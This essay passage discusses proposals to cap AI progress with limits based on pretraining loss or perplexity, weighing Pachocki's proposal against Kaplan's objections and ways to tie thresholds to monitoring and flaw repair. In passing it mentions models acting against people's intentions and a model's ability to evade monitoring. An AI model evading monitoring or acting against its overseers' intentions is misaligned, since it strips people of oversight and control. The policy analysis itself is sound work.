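With probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely fragments. Lower is better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. (Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be figures for the loss.)

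Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, rather than being separate techniques for separate abilities. If so, progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in general. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which would last until laboratories understood their models' behaviour better.

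Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's essay four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed their idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

The most serious objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's overall capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar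 scores on OpenAI's graph although they came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks laboratories could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Even honest laboratories would be hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out, the loss depends on how a developer divides text into fragments and on the data it uses. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's points, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

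### Can a general limit favour beneficial abilities?

Neither Pachocki's measure nor Kaplan's overall score separates good abilities from bad ones. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model that improves at virology and one that improves at tax law may get the same score. A limit on loss would therefore hold back vaccine design along with weapons design. If Pachocki is right that nearly everything comes from one general process, this may be the only kind of limit that works on pretraining, though the experiments with filtered data suggest that developers can be somewhat more selective about specialist knowledge.

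A general limit can still reduce misuse by giving defenders time. It would also make narrow models more attractive, since a small program would be far below the limit whether it reads medical scans or designs toxins.

The push towards reinforcement learning could reduce misuse or increase it. Developers choose the training tasks deliberately, so they could have models practise repairing software and leave out tasks that involve exploiting it. Without some other incentive, though, developers will probably choose tasks that help them sell their models. That means more coding tasks, which also make models better at hacking.

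The conditions for passing a limit can do more to steer research than the limit itself. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which mainly concerns loss of control. Laboratories could add a condition about misuse, such as agreeing not to pass the next threshold until maintainers had patched 80% of serious flaws within 60 days of receiving the reports. A company that wanted to release a stronger model would then have a commercial reason to pay for repairs. It would also have a reason to report fewer flaws or call them minor, so someone other than the companies would have to count them.
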